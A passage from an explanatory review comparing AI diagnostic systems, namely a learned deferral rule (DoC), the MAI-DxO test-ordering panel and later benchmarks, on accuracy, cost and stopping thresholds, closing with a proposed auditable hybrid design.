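| Interview, fixed threshold | 40.6% | 54.6% | 54.4% | 69.8 |
| Interview, DoC | 51.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 42.6 |

Earliness is the share of the conversation remaining when the rule first gives the correct diagnosis, or zero if it never does. The fourth column covers every output from the first diagnosis onward. The reversal score ranges from 0 to 100. It is 0 if the diagnosis stays correct or needs a single correction, and 100 if it switches constantly or never reaches the right answer.

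DoC was more accurate and more stable but slower, especially in the interviews. The two rules were much closer in accuracy by the end of the conversation (80.0% against 75.6% for the ambulance crews, and 59.4% against 58.0% for the interviews). Much of DoC's advantage on first diagnoses therefore came from making them later, and a higher fixed threshold would also delay a classifier's diagnosis. Ge and colleagues tested only a threshold of 0.5, so they haven't shown that a learned rule beats a well-chosen threshold.

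Newer and much larger models did about as well without special training. On the ambulance simulations, Claude Opus 5 got 82.8% of its first diagnoses right and GPT-6 Sol got 75.0%. An ambulance clinician who reviewed DoC's output on all 60 simulations rated it helpful in 35 and harmful in 20.

### Ordering tests under a budget

Other systems choose the tests themselves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark. The doctor or model starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis. Another model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. Each visit costs $300, and most test prices come from a US health system's price list.

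Their own system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors. One tracks the likeliest diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks for consistency. These are the results, with OpenAI's o3 as the model inside MAI-DxO:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
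| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scores 5.6 percentage points higher than the cheapest but costs $4,788 more per case, or about $85,000 in tests for each additional correct diagnosis. But the cheapest version was more accurate than o3 alone at less than a third of the cost, which means much of o3's testing was wasteful. In one case, o3 ordered a brain MRI and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO got it right for $795, with a question about whether the patient had drunk hand sanitizer and a blood test to confirm it.

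The comparison is unfair to the physicians. They were generalists diagnosing cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty, without search engines or help from colleagues. A bigger problem for deferral is that none of the patients was healthy, so the benchmark can't measure how often MAI-DxO would test healthy people or diagnose them with a disease they don't have. It also provides little evidence about when to stop testing someone who is probably well.

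Nori and colleagues also tested models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Grok 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek families, all of which now have successors. Newer models have had less impressive results on other benchmarks. *KlinikeBench* (2026) requires a model to ask the necessary questions, order the necessary tests and name the disease. Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 28.8%. In one experiment, Opus 5 got the diagnosis right 86% of the time but met the test requirement only 54% of the time, so a model can evidently reach the right diagnosis without the tests that would justify it.

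*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tests models on records of real emergency patients with chest pain and penalizes each request for evidence. The best of ten open-weight models diagnosed about half the cases correctly, and every model missed at least a quarter of the time-critical diagnoses. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, and some records don't contain enough information to reach the diagnosis.

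### Does a model that orders tests still need a threshold?

The lower and upper thresholds derived earlier depend on the cost and accuracy of the next test. A 3% risk may justify a $30 blood test but not a biopsy, so when many tests are available, no single pair of thresholds is right for all of them. A model that weighs each test against the information it already has could do better than fixed thresholds, as in the hand-sanitizer case.

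A model has to stop ordering tests at some point, and if it stops while some chance of disease remains, it will miss some cases. MAI-DxO's panel commits to a diagnosis "if certainty exceeds threshold". A tighter budget also leads to fewer tests and more wrong diagnoses.

Training can give a model a confidence threshold that nobody has stated. At the last exchange of a typical conversation, DoC's rewards add up to 0 for a correct first diagnosis, −5.5 for a wrong one and −3.5 for never giving one. Giving a diagnosis therefore scores better on average whenever it has more than about a 36% chance of being right. Ge and colleagues never state this threshold, and the rewards penalize a missed stroke no more than any other wrong diagnosis. A hospital would be unlikely to choose such a rule if it were stated explicitly.

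A hidden stopping rule is also harder to check. With a fixed threshold, a hospital can count the patients just below it and test a sample of them. A model that orders tests chooses a different series for each patient, and how readily it stops may change with the wording of the prompt, as it did with Qwen. Past records are of limited help, because they contain only the tests that doctors ordered. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, a model that requests any other test is told that no result exists, and the request still counts against it, so the benchmark can't show whether a different series of tests would have worked.

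A hospital could combine the two approaches by letting the model choose the tests but clearing a patient only if a separately calibrated risk score is below a fixed lower threshold. The hospital would then have a single threshold to debate and could audit the cleared patients as before. None of these studies tested this arrangement.
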